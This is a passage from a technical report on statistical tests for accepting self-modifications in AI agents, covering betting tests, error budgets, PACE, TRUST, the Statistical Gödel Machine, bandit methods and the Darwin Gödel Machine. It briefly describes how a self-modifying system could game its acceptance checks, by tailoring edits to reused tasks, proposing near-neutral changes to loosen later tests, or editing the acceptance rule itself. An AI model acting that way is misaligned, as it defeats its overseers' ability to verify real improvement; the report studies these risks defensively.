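Wald's test needs only 950 pairs because it drops a candidate once the ratio falls to 0.21, though this makes it miss a fifth of real gains. The betting test has no such limit, so without a maximum number of pairs it would run forever on at least 95% of useless candidates. With a maximum of about 2,200 pairs, it accepts the example candidate 80% of the time, after an average of about 1,300 pairs, but it uses nearly the full 2,200 on a useless one. A system whose proposals are mostly useless would therefore need a lot of trials. The tester can also abandon a candidate whenever the test's wealth falls very low. This will discard some real gains, but it cannot increase false acceptances because it only removes opportunities to accept.

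### The cost of not knowing the gain

The stake of 0.2 was right only because the example specifies the candidate's win rate, which a real tester has to guess. The tester can instead divide the starting wealth among several stakes and add up the results, which Ramdas and colleagues call the method of mixtures. Suppose the tester splits the money equally between two accounts, always using a stake of 0.2 in one and 0.5 in the other. The total is at least half of what either stake would have produced with all the money, so it reaches 20 by the time the better stake alone would have reached 40. For the example candidate, this adds at most about 340 pairs on average.

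A mixture can cover many possible gains, but no test can cover arbitrarily small ones for free. Jamieson, Malloy and colleagues (2013), in *lil' UCB*, restate a theorem that Farrell proved in 1964. It concerns independent, normally distributed observations with variance 1 and an unknown mean Δ that isn't zero. A test has to decide whether Δ is positive or negative, with an error probability of at most δ for every possible value. Its expected length E[T] then satisfies

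limsup (as Δ → 0) of E[T] / (Δ⁻² × ln ln Δ⁻²) ≥ 2 − 4δ

So, as the gain shrinks, the expected length must repeatedly exceed the familiar 1/Δ² by a factor that itself grows without limit.

The law of the iterated logarithm explains the extra factor. If a test may run for any length of time, its threshold after t trials must stay above √(2t ln ln t), or a useless candidate will eventually cross it. A candidate with gain Δ builds up a lead of about tΔ, which reaches that threshold when t ≈ 2Δ⁻² × ln ln Δ⁻². Agrawal and colleagues show that the same factor arises far beyond normal distributions, including for scores confined to a fixed range. They also show that, among gains that shrink towards zero in regular exponential steps, a test can be tuned to avoid the factor at only a sparse set.

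The double logarithm grows very slowly. In the running example, σ²/Δ² is about 250, and ln ln 250 is 1.7. If the gain were ten times smaller and the noise unchanged, σ²/Δ² would rise a hundredfold, but its double logarithm would rise only to 2.3. A tester can avoid the double logarithm altogether by naming the smallest gain worth having, which the fixed-length test already required. For any practical number of trials, the choice of stake matters much more than the double logarithm.

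### PACE, a betting test for self-modifying agents

*PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) applied the betting test to agents that edit their own prompts. Each agent was a Qwen2.5 language model with fixed weights and 0.5, 1.5 or 3 billion parameters, and its main task was grade-school maths. In every round, a separate language model proposed one change to the agent's instructions. Most such systems use the naive rule of keeping any change that raises the score, which the paper calls greedy. PACE runs the incumbent and the candidate on the same tasks and stakes half its wealth on each discordant pair. It accepts the candidate if the wealth reaches 20 and rejects it if the tasks run out first.

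Both rules reused the same 40 development tasks in every round. A separate audit measured the effect of each accepted change on 120 tasks that were not available to either rule. An acceptance counted as false if accuracy on the audit tasks did not rise.

ZayxShawn tested the rules under two regimes. In the controlled regime, the agent started with one deliberately harmful instruction, so a large improvement was available among many useless edits. In the stochastic regime, no large improvement was available, and the agent sampled its answers at random, as deployed agents usually do. The main controlled experiments used five random seeds, and the stochastic ones used three.

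| Regime and model | Greedy: changes accepted per run (share false) | PACE: changes accepted per run (share false) | Greedy: change in accuracy | PACE: change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled, 1.5B | 3.4 (42%) | 1.0 (0%) | +57 points | +57 points |
| Controlled, 3B | 3.0 (30%) | 1.0 (0%) | +54 points | +74 points |
| Stochastic, 0.5B | 20.7 (82%) | 0.3 (33%) | −5 points | 0 |
| Stochastic, 1.5B | 15.3 (72%) | 0.3 (33%) | −3 points | −1 point |
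| Stochastic, 3B | 13.3 (100%) | 0.0 | 0 | 0 |

In the controlled regime, PACE found the planted improvement in every run and accepted nothing else. It needed about 18% fewer evaluations than the greedy rule, for example 1,712 against 2,080 with the 1.5B model. The 20-point advantage with the 3B model is less certain than it looks, because the greedy rule's results varied by 30 points from seed to seed. Each 33% entry for PACE probably represents one false acceptance in three runs.

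The greedy rule accepted far more changes than PACE, and this difference doesn't depend on the audit. In the stochastic regime, the greedy rule accepted 13 to 21 rewrites of the agent's instructions per run, while PACE accepted hardly any. On a second set of arithmetic problems and on multiple-choice science questions, greedy agents accepted 12 to 16 changes per run and PACE accepted none.

The labels "false" and "harmful" are less reliable. If two versions disagree on 10% of tasks, a 120-task audit will show no improvement about 29% of the time when the candidate is really two points better. It will show an improvement about 44% of the time when the candidate is exactly as good as the incumbent.

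The experiments also provide little evidence for early stopping itself. A fixed-length paired test accepted the planted improvement just as reliably, and it also accepted fewer than one change per run in the stochastic regime. The study has a single author and uses one family of small models, and its agents modified only prompts.

ZayxShawn states that the theorem limits the probability of false acceptance to 5% for each candidate separately, so a long run of useless candidates can still produce many errors. The proof also assumes that a useless candidate has at most an even chance on each discordant pair. If the proposer learns which of the 40 reused tasks the agent fails, it can tailor edits to them, and the bets are no longer fair. The paper treats this as an empirical question.

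### The size of the bet

The planted improvement was very easy to detect with the 1.5B model because it added 57 points. At a stake of one half, eight straight wins are enough for acceptance, since 1.5⁸ = 25.6, and a candidate that good can get them in about fourteen tasks. As expected, PACE still accepted the improvement when ZayxShawn tightened α to 0.01 or cut the development set to 20 tasks. When a milder harmful instruction left only about 18 points to gain, the average improvement under PACE was 14 points.

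The candidate in the running example is much harder to detect with this stake. With λ = 0.5, the average logarithm of the wealth rises only if the candidate wins more than about 63% of discordant pairs, and this one wins 60%. Its expected wealth grows by 10% per discordant pair, but only because of a few very lucky runs. In a typical run, the wealth shrinks by about 3% per pair. Even with unlimited trials, the test would miss this candidate slightly more than half the time. On 40 tasks, where the versions disagree only about four times, it would accept the candidate less than once in a thousand attempts.

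The table below compares four tests on the running example. The two betting tests use at most 2,200 pairs, and all four keep false acceptances to about 5% or less.

| Test | Average pairs, real gain | Average pairs, no gain | Chance of accepting the real gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed length | 1,540 | 1,540 | 80% |
| Wald's test | 950 | 660 | 80% |
| Betting, stake 0.2 | 1,300 | 2,160 | 80% |
| Betting, stake 0.5 | 1,500 | 2,120 | 42% |

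A betting test can therefore be valid without being powerful. Ville's inequality holds for any stake between 0 and 1, however badly chosen, so the 5% guarantee holds even when the test is unlikely to detect an improvement. ZayxShawn acknowledges that PACE is the wrong tool when real gains are likely to be tiny and missing one does more harm than adopting a useless change.

Too small a stake can also slow the test. If a candidate wins 75% of discordant pairs, reaching a wealth of 20 takes about 23 of them with a stake of 0.5 and 37 with a stake of 0.2. That candidate passes either way, but too large a stake can make the test miss a small gain altogether. For small gains, the wealth stops growing once the stake is about twice the best one, or about 0.4 for this report's example candidate.

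## Errors that accumulate over many modifications

The tests described so far limit the chance of error for one proposed change. A system that keeps modifying itself runs a new test for each proposal, and the share of mistakes among the changes it accepts depends on what fraction of its proposals are good.

Suppose one proposed change in ten is a real improvement, with the two-point gain of the running example, and the other nine make no difference. Out of 100 proposals, the fixed-length test accepts on average eight of the ten real improvements and 4.5 of the 90 useless changes, so 36% of the accepted changes are useless. If only one proposal in a hundred is a real improvement, that share rises to 86%. The test works as designed in both cases, because its 5% error rate is the chance that it accepts a useless change, not the chance that an accepted change is useless.

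Most of these false acceptances do little direct harm. The test accepts 5% of candidates with zero gain, but it would accept fewer than one in 50,000 candidates that lose two points. Short tests are less selective. The naive rule, which adopts any candidate that solves more of 100 tasks than the current system, would accept about one in five of these harmful candidates.

### Two kinds of error budget

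An error budget limits false acceptances over a whole series of tests. It can limit either the *familywise error rate*, which is the probability of at least one false acceptance, or the *false discovery rate*, which is the expected share of acceptances that are false (counted as zero if the system accepts nothing). In the example above, where the system tests 100 proposals at the 5% level, the familywise error rate is 99% and the false discovery rate is about 36%.

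The two rates are equal if every proposal is useless, because then a single acceptance makes the false share 100%, but they differ once some proposals are real improvements. To bring the false share down to 5% in the example, the tester must test each candidate at a level of about 0.47%, which takes 2,950 pairs for the first candidate and the same number for the thousandth. This calculation requires knowing that one proposal in ten is a real improvement, but some methods adjust the level to the number of changes accepted so far.

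Wu and colleagues chose the familywise rate in the first version of their paper, from October 2025, because one harmful change can permanently degrade a system. That is a good reason if the system can't return to an earlier version. If it can, or if later changes can repair the damage, a few false acceptances may do less harm than many missed improvements. A weakness of the false discovery rate is that it counts a change that ruins the system the same as one that does nothing.

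### What a lifetime budget costs

Suppose the tester wants at most a 5% chance of ever making a false acceptance, however long the series. They can test candidate number k at the level 0.05/[k(k+1)]. Since 1/[k(k+1)] equals 1/k − 1/(k+1), nearly all the terms cancel in the sum of the levels, which comes to 0.05 over an endless series. By the *union bound*, the probability of at least one error is no greater than the sum of the separate error probabilities, even if the tests aren't independent.

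For the running example at 80% power, the number of pairs grows as follows.

| Test number | Level | Pairs needed |
|---|---|---|
| No lifetime budget | 5% | 1,540 |
| 1 | 2.5% | 1,950 |
| 10 | 0.045% | 4,300 |
| 100 | 0.0005% | 6,900 |
| 1,000 | 0.000005% | 9,500 |

Each tenfold increase in the number of tests adds roughly 2,500 pairs per test. The growth is logarithmic because the normal curve falls off so steeply that raising the threshold slightly greatly reduces the error rate. The first ten tests together need about 34,700 pairs, compared with 15,400 without the lifetime budget. If the tester knows in advance that there will be only ten tests, they can split the 5% equally, and each test needs about 2,900 pairs.

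This is a small burden for a system that can always collect more trials, but a severe one when each test has a fixed length.

### The Statistical Gödel Machine

Wu and colleagues' Statistical Gödel Machine has a lifetime budget. The system screens each candidate on a few trials and, if the candidate looks promising, runs a confirmation test on fresh trials. Only confirmation tests use up the budget.

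The September 2026 revision of the paper proves that the probability of ever adopting a candidate with a zero or negative gain is at most the total error budget. The tester must commit to the candidate, the incumbent and the significance level before the confirmation trials begin, and each test must be valid given everything that has happened so far. A failed confirmation still uses up its share of the budget. If the measure of success also stays the same, performance on that measure can only rise over a series of changes with no false acceptances. The proof again uses the union bound, and the revision acknowledges that earlier work on testing streams of hypotheses provided this kind of control.

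The original version didn't satisfy these conditions. It measured evidence with a betting test but carried the gambler's wealth over from one candidate to the next, so a useless candidate could pass because of wealth left over from a strong one. The revision's simulations reset the wealth to 1 for each candidate.

One experiment in the revision uses a program that estimates 36 integrals numerically and can change how finely it divides the interval. When the program adopted every change that passed the screening, 76.5% of runs adopted at least one harmful change. With budgeted confirmation tests, no run did, but the program needed 8.9 times as many evaluations. Confirming each change at the 5% level without a lifetime budget also produced no false acceptances, and it used fewer evaluations than the budgeted tests. The experiment is good evidence for confirming changes on fresh trials but gives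 no reason to add a lifetime budget.

The simulated runs show what a system can lose by keeping to the budget. Each run had 40 rounds, and the candidates were a mix of strong gains, weak gains, useless changes and harmful ones. A confirmation test could use at most 512 observations. In the settings below, the chance of a strong candidate stayed constant, and utility is the sum of the true gains and losses from the changes accepted during a run.

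| Size of a strong gain | Rule | Runs with a false acceptance | Real gains accepted per run | Final utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 5% per test | 3.95% | 5.4 | 1.30 |
| 0.25 | Lifetime budget | 0.15% | 5.0 | 1.25 |
| 0.10 | 5% per test | 3.95% | 1.3 | 0.12 |
| 0.10 | Lifetime budget | 0.15% | 0.3 | 0.03 |

Even without the budget, only about 4% of runs contained a false acceptance. The screening removed two-thirds of the useless candidates, and the betting test, which was applied to the results only three times, erred much less often than its 5% limit allowed. Nearly all the changes that were still falsely accepted had no effect. With strong gains of 0.10, the budget therefore reduced final utility by three-quarters to prevent errors that almost never did damage. The budget would compare better in a simulation with more dangerous candidates.

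The revision's only test on a learning system consists of the two decisions about an image classifier described earlier. The first candidate passed and the second failed. Two decisions are too few to show how well a lifetime budget works, and Wu and colleagues don't claim otherwise.

The revision also no longer counts some acceptances that the 2025 version reported. One was a change to the training of a classifier on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, which raised accuracy by an average of 2.35 points over 25 pairs of training runs. Accuracy could in principle differ by up to 100 points in either direction, so with a 10% error rate, Hoeffding's inequality requires an average gain of about 43 points to certify an improvement from 25 pairs. The improvement was almost certainly real, since the reported spread puts it at least 13 standard errors above zero, but it was too small for this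 method to certify. The revision also finds that the plotted bounds for a simulated lunar lander don't support the acceptance reported in 2025, and it treats a 40-round learning run as exploratory.

### When the length of a test is fixed

A lifetime error budget makes each later test stricter, so a test with a fixed number of observations loses power. In the simulation, a candidate with a gain of 0.10 that reached confirmation passed 28.7% of the time at the 5% level. Under the lifetime budget, it passed 23.6% of the time if it was the first candidate to reach confirmation, but 1.0% of the time if it was the fortieth. Even the best possible test of 512 observations would accept the fortieth only 4% of the time.

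Wu and colleagues prove that under such conditions the total number of acceptances is finite. Suppose no possible set of results is more than C times as probable under the candidate's true gain as under a gain of zero. A test that accepts a useless candidate with probability α then accepts this one with probability at most C × α. Adding up over all tests gives

expected number of acceptances ≤ C × (total error budget)

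The right-hand side is finite, so the system eventually stops accepting changes, even if every proposal is an improvement. For N observations that are each +1 or −1, C is at most 2^N.

The proposition rules out a procedure that divides a fixed budget among its tests, gives every test the same bounded supply of evidence and still accepts changes forever. It doesn't usefully limit when the acceptances stop, because with 512 observations and a 5% budget, the bound is a number with 153 digits. It also doesn't show that a safe system must stop improving. In the running example, the number of pairs per test grows with the logarithm of the test number and the power stays at 80%, so a system that keeps finding two-point gains will keep accepting them. The revision adds that a lifetime guarantee doesn't require every procedure to divide a fixed total among its tests.

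### TRUST, a budget for the share of mistakes

Gao, Qi and Cui (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*, control the false share instead. Their method, TRUST, starts with a budget q and uses part of it for each test. If the system has already accepted R changes, a test at level α uses only α/(R + 1), so tests at the same level use less of the budget as the system accepts more changes.

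This works because a false acceptance is a smaller share of the total when the system has accepted more changes. If the system accepts a bad change after R earlier ones, that change makes up at most 1/(R + 1) of the final total. The chance of accepting it is at most α, so it adds at most α/(R + 1) to the expected false share. The system counts this amount for every test and keeps the sum at or below q, so the expected false share is also at most q. A language model chooses how much of q to use on each candidate, and the guarantee holds even if it chooses badly, because it has to choose before the test.

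TRUST also tolerates losses. It tests only whether a candidate loses ten points or more, and the budget in the main experiments was 30%. Under the theorem, then, at most 30% of accepted changes lose ten points or more, on average. A change that loses nine points doesn't count as an error. This tolerance makes short tests feasible, since about 43 pairs are enough to show, at the 5% level and with 80% power, that the candidate in the running example doesn't lose ten points.

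Gao and colleagues tested two language models on HotpotQA (questions that require several facts), DROP (reading comprehension with arithmetic) and APPS (programming problems), which made six settings. They ran each rule five times in each setting, with 30 rounds per run. Each round tested one candidate on up to 40 tasks from a pool of 200. They measured the results on a separate set of 300 tasks and counted an accepted change as false if it didn't raise the score there. The following averages over the six settings include PACE, the betting test without a budget across rounds, and two versions of the Statistical Gödel Machine.

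| Rule | Final gain | False share of accepted changes | Share of real improvements accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 23.6 points | 45.6% | 51% |
| PACE | 22.4 points | 1.1% | 8% |
| Lifetime budget, Hoeffding | 2.8 points | 0% | 0.6% |
| Lifetime budget, Bernstein | 0 points | 0% | 0% |
| TRUST | 24.8 points | 2.8% | 14% |

TRUST clearly made fewer mistakes than the greedy rule, which adopts any candidate with a higher score. In one case, the greedy rule adopted an instruction to check programs against the first example. Results improved on four of 40 problems, got worse on two and stayed the same on 34, but performance on the separate test set fell. When two equally good versions differ on six tasks, the candidate will win at least four of them by chance about a third of the time.

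TRUST's advantage in final performance is much less certain. TRUST finished only 1.2 points ahead of the greedy rule on average, a difference within the noise of five runs per setting, and the greedy rule finished ahead in two of the six settings. Gao and colleagues deliberately gave the starting agents weaknesses, so a few large repairs account for much of the improvement, and every rule that could accept those repairs did well. The greedy rule's mistakes lowered its score by about five points at the worst moment of a typical run, but it also accepted more than three times the share of real improvements that TRUST did.

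The comparison with PACE doesn't show that a budget across rounds reduces errors either, because PACE had no such budget and a slightly lower false share. TRUST gained more because it was more permissive. With its default allocation, TRUST accepts a first-round candidate that has five wins and no losses on 40 right-or-wrong tasks, whereas PACE requires eight wins. The difference is mostly due to TRUST's ten-point tolerance. TRUST treats a tie as evidence that the candidate isn't ten points worse, so a candidate that ties on all 40 tasks raises the wealth from 1 to about 9, against the 100 needed for acceptance. In PACE, ties leave the wealth unchanged.

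The versions with a lifetime error budget accepted three changes across all their runs. Gao and colleagues conclude that such budgets are too conservative in practice, but the main obstacle was their choice of test, which made the trial unfair to lifetime budgets. With 40 tasks, Hoeffding's inequality requires a lead of 32 points in the first round and 52 in the last, even with a generous total budget of 50%. For right-or-wrong scores, an exact test with the same budget would accept a change with three wins and no losses in the first round, or eight wins and no losses in the last.

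### Small tolerated losses that add up

No run in these experiments got much worse under TRUST, but its guarantee doesn't rule out bio-creep, the gradual decline that small tolerated losses can cause. The term comes from drug trials, where a new drug may only have to be not much worse than the current one, and the next drug is then compared with the new one.

In *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) studied the same danger for diagnostic software. The US Food and Drug Administration had until then approved only locked algorithms, which don't change after approval, and was considering letting companies update their algorithms under an agreed procedure. They treat such a procedure as an acceptance rule and let the manufacturer propose any change, including a harmful one.

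Diagnostic software is judged on at least two scores. Sensitivity is the share of sick patients it identifies, and specificity is the share of healthy patients it clears. Feng and colleagues call an update acceptable if it improves at least one score and doesn't lower the other by more than a set margin, which was five points in their simulations. This seems reasonable for a single update, but a series of acceptable updates can lower both scores. Suppose one update lowers sensitivity by 2.5 points and raises specificity by 1.25, the next does the reverse, and later updates keep alternating. Each update is acceptable, but every two lower both scores by 1.25 points.

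In a simulation of this case, a rule that compared each candidate only with the latest approved version let both scores get substantially worse. A rule that compared candidates only with the original version lost earlier gains when the proposed versions first improved and then alternately got worse and better, because an update could be worse than the latest approved version and still beat the original. The rules that avoided both problems required a candidate to be acceptable compared with every version approved so far.

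These rules also had error budgets. One limits the expected number of bad approvals in a moving window of time, and the amount a test used returns to the budget when the test leaves the window. With an infinitely long window, the budget only shrinks, and the rule loses its power to approve anything. The simulations used a window of 15 time steps, which keeps the rule able to approve changes but does not limit errors over the software's whole life. In the simulation with alternating proposals, the rule that compared candidates only with the latest version gave less protection but had the highest average performance, because it tested at a less strict level.

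The other rule limits a ratio, much as TRUST does, but adds a safeguard. Feng and colleagues point out that a manufacturer could gain approvals by alternating between two versions that are each acceptable compared with the other. Their rule therefore adds to the error budget only when a version proves superior to the previous benchmark, whereas TRUST adds to it with every acceptance, even of a change that loses a few points. Under TRUST, a system could propose many nearly neutral changes to make its later tests easier to pass, and the false share would look better even if nothing had improved.

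Strict tests for improvement avoid bio-creep as long as they make no errors, but they reject changes that only make a system cheaper or simpler. A tester who wants to allow such changes can measure the tolerated loss against the best version so far.

### Testing again on the same tasks

The calculations so far assume that every test uses fresh tasks. Ten tests under the lifetime budget then need about 34,700 pairs. Most benchmarks contain far fewer tasks than that, so self-modifying systems usually test every version on the same ones.

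Reusing tasks exaggerates gains even if the proposals are random guesses. Suppose a system tests 100 candidates on the same 1,540 tasks, and each is exactly as good as the incumbent but disagrees with it on 10% of tasks. The measured gains have a standard deviation of about 0.8 points, and the highest of 100 such values is on average 2.5 standard deviations above zero. The best candidate will therefore seem about two points better than the incumbent, the same as the real improvement in the running example, but its advantage will disappear on new tasks.

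As with PACE, the problem gets worse if the proposer can see which tasks the agent failed and tailor its edits to them. Statisticians call this *adaptive overfitting*. A series of proposals that each build on what scored well before is enough to cause it, even without any intention to cheat. Stricter levels alone don't help, because their error rates no longer hold for a candidate tailored to the test.

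Testers can avoid the problem by waiting for new data. Feng and colleagues, for example, use only patient records collected after a model was proposed. They also mention methods developed for competitions that judge many entries on the same data, including the reusable holdout (Dwork and co-authors, 2015) and the Ladder (Blum and Hardt, 2015). Both limit how much the reported results reveal about that data.

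Revealing less to the proposer lets the tester reuse one set of tasks for a whole series of tests. Suppose the proposer never sees the tasks or the scores and learns only whether each candidate passed. In a series of ten tests, there is one possible first candidate, at most two possible second candidates (one for each outcome of the first test), at most four possible third candidates, and so on, for a total of at most 1,023 possible comparisons. All of them are determined before anyone looks at the test data. If the tester allows each comparison an error probability of 0.05/1,023, the chance of any false acceptance stays below 5% whichever path the series takes. This requires about 5,600 tasks for the whole series, while ten separate sets would require 29,000 in total, even with the 5% error budget split equally among the tests. For 100 tests, a single reused set requires about 39,000 tasks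 and separate sets require about 425,000.

Reusing tasks across tests can greatly reduce the number needed if the proposer learns very little from each test. But self-improving agents rely on detailed feedback. Once the proposer sees scores or individual failures, it could propose so many different candidates next that this argument gives no useful limit. The obvious compromise is to keep two sets of tasks, one that the proposer may study freely and one for which it sees only whether each change was accepted.

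Gao and colleagues use feedback from earlier rounds and reuse each validation task about six times on average. They correct for this by assuming that familiarity can make a bad candidate look better by at most a fixed amount, equivalent to two points in the main experiments. In one setting, the false share was 23% without the correction, 10% with it and zero with a correction three times as large. But they have no method for estimating the right amount from data, so the guarantee depends on a guess.

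Wu and colleagues reuse tasks without such a guess by testing a narrower claim. They fix the candidate before drawing tasks at random, with replacement, from a pool that never changes. This gives a valid test of the candidate's average gain over that pool, even if the proposer has studied every task in it. They use this argument to justify their decisions about the image classifier. A system could still pass the test validly by memorising the pool, and the test wouldn't show whether it had improved on new images.

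### Limiting which versions the system can reach

A more general guarantee for reused data relies on limiting the versions a system could ever become. *On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* measures the variety of those versions by their *VC dimension*, the largest number of inputs that they could label in every possible combination. A set of versions with a high VC dimension can fit almost any small sample, including its chance patterns, so success on that sample is weak evidence of success on new data.

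The paper's main theorem concerns the set of all predictors that the system could reach through its own rule for modifying itself. Given enough independent examples, some learning method can come close to the best of these predictors on any distribution of data if and only if the set has finite VC dimension. Even if each class of versions is simple, the union of many such classes can have infinite VC dimension. For instance, an agent that may always add one more term to a formula can eventually fit anything, even though each step is small and improves the score.

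The paper turns this into an acceptance rule with two conditions. The candidate must belong to a family with a capped VC dimension K, which the tester chose before seeing the validation data. Its measured error must also be lower than the incumbent's by at least 2ε + τ. Here τ is the smallest improvement worth having, and ε is an allowance for chance that has the form

ε ≈ constant × √((K + ln(1/δ))/n)

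for n validation examples and an error probability δ. With probability at least 1 − δ, the measured error of every version in the family is within ε of its true error. The allowance appears twice because the measurements of both the candidate and the incumbent can be wrong. Since this covers the whole family at once, the same examples can serve for any number of tests, and every accepted change reduces the true error by at least τ.

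The number of accepted changes is again finite, but for a much better reason than under a shrinking budget. Each accepted change lowers the error by at least τ, and the error can't fall below the family's minimum.

The guarantee requires a very large number of tasks for realistic systems. If an agent can use any prompt of 200 tokens from a vocabulary of 131,072, the family of possible prompts is finite, so Hoeffding's inequality and the union bound give the number of tasks needed. To be reasonably sure of detecting a two-point gain, the tester needs ε to be half a point, which takes about 47 million tasks. Retraining the weights of a large network would create a far larger family. The number is so high because the guarantee covers every possible prompt, including the worst one anyone could find after studying the test data, and a proposer would never think of most of them. The earlier calculation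 with ten tests needed only 5,600 tasks because restricting the feedback left at most 1,023 comparisons to guard against.

The acceptance rule also has to be protected from the system itself. If the system can edit the rule, it may weaken the limit on its versions, since that limit rejects changes that would raise its score. *On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* suggests making the rule unchangeable, enforcing it from outside, or requiring every change to the rule to preserve the same limit. The last option needs a further rule to check those changes, which raises the same problem again, and the paper doesn't claim to have solved it.

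## Choosing among many candidate modifications

A self-modifying system often has several candidates at once, or a proposer that can always supply another, and must divide its trials among them. Statisticians call this a *multi-armed bandit* problem, after an old name for slot machines, "one-armed bandits". A gambler faces several machines with unknown average payouts and decides after each play which to play next. Here each machine is a version of the system, and each play is a trial.

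A gambler choosing among slot machines wants to win money while learning which one pays best, and a system that learns on real customers likewise has to perform well while it learns. On a benchmark, only the version chosen at the end matters, not the scores earned during testing. Finding the best version in this setting is called *best-arm identification*. *On the Complexity of Best-Arm Identification in Multi-Armed Bandit Models* (Kaufmann, Cappé and Garivier, 2014) distinguishes two forms of the problem. With fixed confidence, the tester sets an error probability δ and runs trials until they can name the best version with at most that chance of being wrong. With a fixed budget, the tester has a set number of trials and tries to minimize the chance of a wrong choice. Methods designed for winning money do badly at both, because they rarely play the second-best machine and so take a long time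 to establish which of the top two is better.

### The cost of finding the best version

Let Δ_i be version i's *gap*, the best version's true score minus its own. For the best version itself, Δ_i is its lead over the runner-up. The number of trials needed to name the best version with error probability δ is roughly proportional to

H × ln(1/δ), where H = Σ 1/Δ_i²

The sum runs over all versions, so each one adds trials in proportion to 1/Δ_i². No method can avoid this. Suppose one version succeeds on 70% of tasks and the best succeeds on 72%. If the first version instead succeeded on slightly more than 72%, with all the others unchanged, it would be the right choice. Only trials of that version can distinguish the two cases. By the Kullback–Leibler argument used earlier for a single comparison, the tester needs about 2σ²/Δ_i² × ln(1/δ) trials of it, where σ² is the variance of its score.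 The same reasoning applies to every other inferior version.

When two versions tie for best, the gap is zero and H is infinite. Many self-modifications have no effect, so ties are common, and the tester has to accept any version within some tolerance ε of the best. *The Sample Complexity of Exploration in the Multi-Armed Bandit Problem* (Mannor and Tsitsiklis, 2004) proves that for n versions this takes at least a constant times (n/ε²) × ln(1/δ) trials in the worst case. The best methods match this bound up to a constant factor, so the number of trials needed in the worst case grows in proportion to the number of candidates.

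These results are better at showing how the number of trials needed grows than at predicting the number itself. For one well-known method, Kaufmann and colleagues cite an upper bound of 292 × H trials for each unit of ln(1/δ), which is probably far more than the method needs in practice.

### Dropping weak versions early

Suppose a tester has an incumbent and seven candidates. One candidate succeeds on 72% of tasks. The incumbent and two candidates succeed on 70%, two other candidates on 66%, and the last two on 62%. All the versions attempt the same tasks, and the difference between any two versions' scores on a task has a variance of 0.10, as in the running example.

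*Successive elimination* runs every surviving version on each new task and drops a version once another has clearly beaten it. The tester can apply the betting test to each pair of versions and drop a version when a bet against it reaches a wealth of 140. Only seven bets could wrongly remove the best version, each with a probability of at most 1/140, so the total chance of losing it is at most 5%. If the stakes are well matched to the gaps, a version lasts about 2 × 0.10 × ln 140/Δ_i² tasks. That is about 100 tasks for versions ten points behind, 275 for those six points behind and 2,470 for those two points behind. The whole procedure takes about 10,600 runs, 93% of them on the four strongest versions, compared with 19,800 if all eight versions continued to the end.

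*Successive halving* divides a fixed budget equally among rounds and drops the worse half of the versions after each round. With 4,800 runs and three rounds, all eight versions first attempt 200 tasks each. The best four then attempt another 400 each, and the best two of those attempt another 800 each. By the normal approximation, this picks the 72% version about 95% of the time. Giving each version 600 tasks would use the same budget and pick it about 86% of the time.

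Halving doesn't require the tester to know the gaps, but not knowing them can increase the number of trials needed. *Tight (Lower) Bounds for the Fixed Budget Best Arm Identification Bandit Problem* (2016) proves that on some problems every fixed-budget method needs more trials, by a factor that grows with the logarithm of the number of versions. Methods that discard versions in rounds come within a constant factor of this limit.

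Neither procedure shows whether the winner should replace the incumbent. Halving always returns a version, so if all eight versions were equally good, it would return a candidate instead of the incumbent seven times out of eight. The tester still has to compare the winner with the incumbent on fresh tasks, because the winner's score is partly luck.

### Candidates that keep arriving

A language model can propose edits indefinitely, so the tester can't try them all even once. This is an *infinitely-armed bandit* problem, in which the tester must keep deciding whether to learn more about a candidate already tried or try a new one. Missing a good candidate matters less than it would with a fixed set, because the model will propose another good one.

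Suppose one candidate in twenty has the two-point gain of the running example and the others have no effect. Wald's test uses about 950 pairs on a good candidate and 660 on a useless one, or roughly 670 on average. Only 4% of candidates are both good and accepted, so the system tests 25 candidates on average, using about 17,000 pairs, for each true improvement it accepts. It also accepts about 1.2 useless candidates among those 25. More than 90% of the pairs are used to test useless candidates.

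The table varies one parameter at a time, except in the last row, which changes both the level and the power.

| Situation | Pairs per true improvement | False acceptances per true improvement |
|---|---|---|
| One good proposal in twenty, 5% level, 80% power | 16,900 | 1.2 |
| One good proposal in five | 4,500 | 0.25 |
| A free screen passes 80% of good and 30% of useless proposals | 7,000 | 0.45 |
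| Level of 0.5% | 20,600 | 0.12 |
| Level of 0.5% and power of 50% | 14,300 | 0.19 |

Better proposals help most. If the good edits were larger, gaining four points each, and the tester planned for that, finding each one would take about 5,800 pairs, even if only one in twenty proposals were good. The number of pairs needed per point gained would fall by a factor of nearly six.

Cutting the false acceptance rate tenfold adds only 22% to the number of trials needed per improvement found. The test still drops most useless candidates almost as early, and the higher bar affects only candidates that come close to passing. The test in the last row also drops a candidate when the likelihood ratio falls to about 0.5, instead of 0.2. It misses half of the good candidates, but it needs fewer trials per improvement found than the original test and accepts far fewer useless candidates. High power is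 worth the extra trials when good candidates are scarce or hard to produce, but not when producing another candidate takes almost no effort.

Screening helps little unless it adds new information. Suppose the tester first runs each candidate on 100 pairs, and only those that are ahead go on to the main test, which uses fresh tasks. This screen passes 68% of good candidates and 44% of useless ones, but the number of pairs needed per improvement falls only to about 15,000. Wald's test already drops candidates that start badly, so a preliminary round of the same kind of trial mostly duplicates it. A quick judgement from another source, such as someone reading the code, could save much more.

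### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The Darwin Gödel Machine of Zhang and colleagues keeps an archive of coding agents that produce modified copies of themselves. It has no test for improvement, so a copy joins the archive whatever its score, provided it compiles and can still edit code. About half of the new agents met this condition in the run on SWE-bench Verified. The system chooses parents at random, favouring agents with high scores and few working children, but every agent without a perfect score has some chance of being chosen.

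A run produces 80 agents and tests them in stages. On SWE-bench Verified, each new agent first attempts ten tasks. If it still works, it attempts 50 more. It attempts another 140 only if it has solved more than 40% of the first 60 and ranks among the top two in the archive. This resembles successive halving, although the thresholds are rules of thumb.

The best agent's score rose from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench Verified. On Polyglot, a benchmark of 225 programming tasks in six languages, it rose from 14% to 38% on the 50 tasks used in the search, but only from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full benchmark. The gain measured during the search was therefore about seven points too high.

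Most of the gain was still real. The agent that evolved on SWE-bench Verified scored 28.9% on Polyglot, which its search had never used, while the original agent scored 14.2%. That difference is nearly four standard errors, even without pairing the results by task. Other transfers are much less convincing. When Zhang and colleagues tested the agent from the Polyglot run with two other language models, it beat the original by 1.3 and 1.2 points, or about three tasks each.

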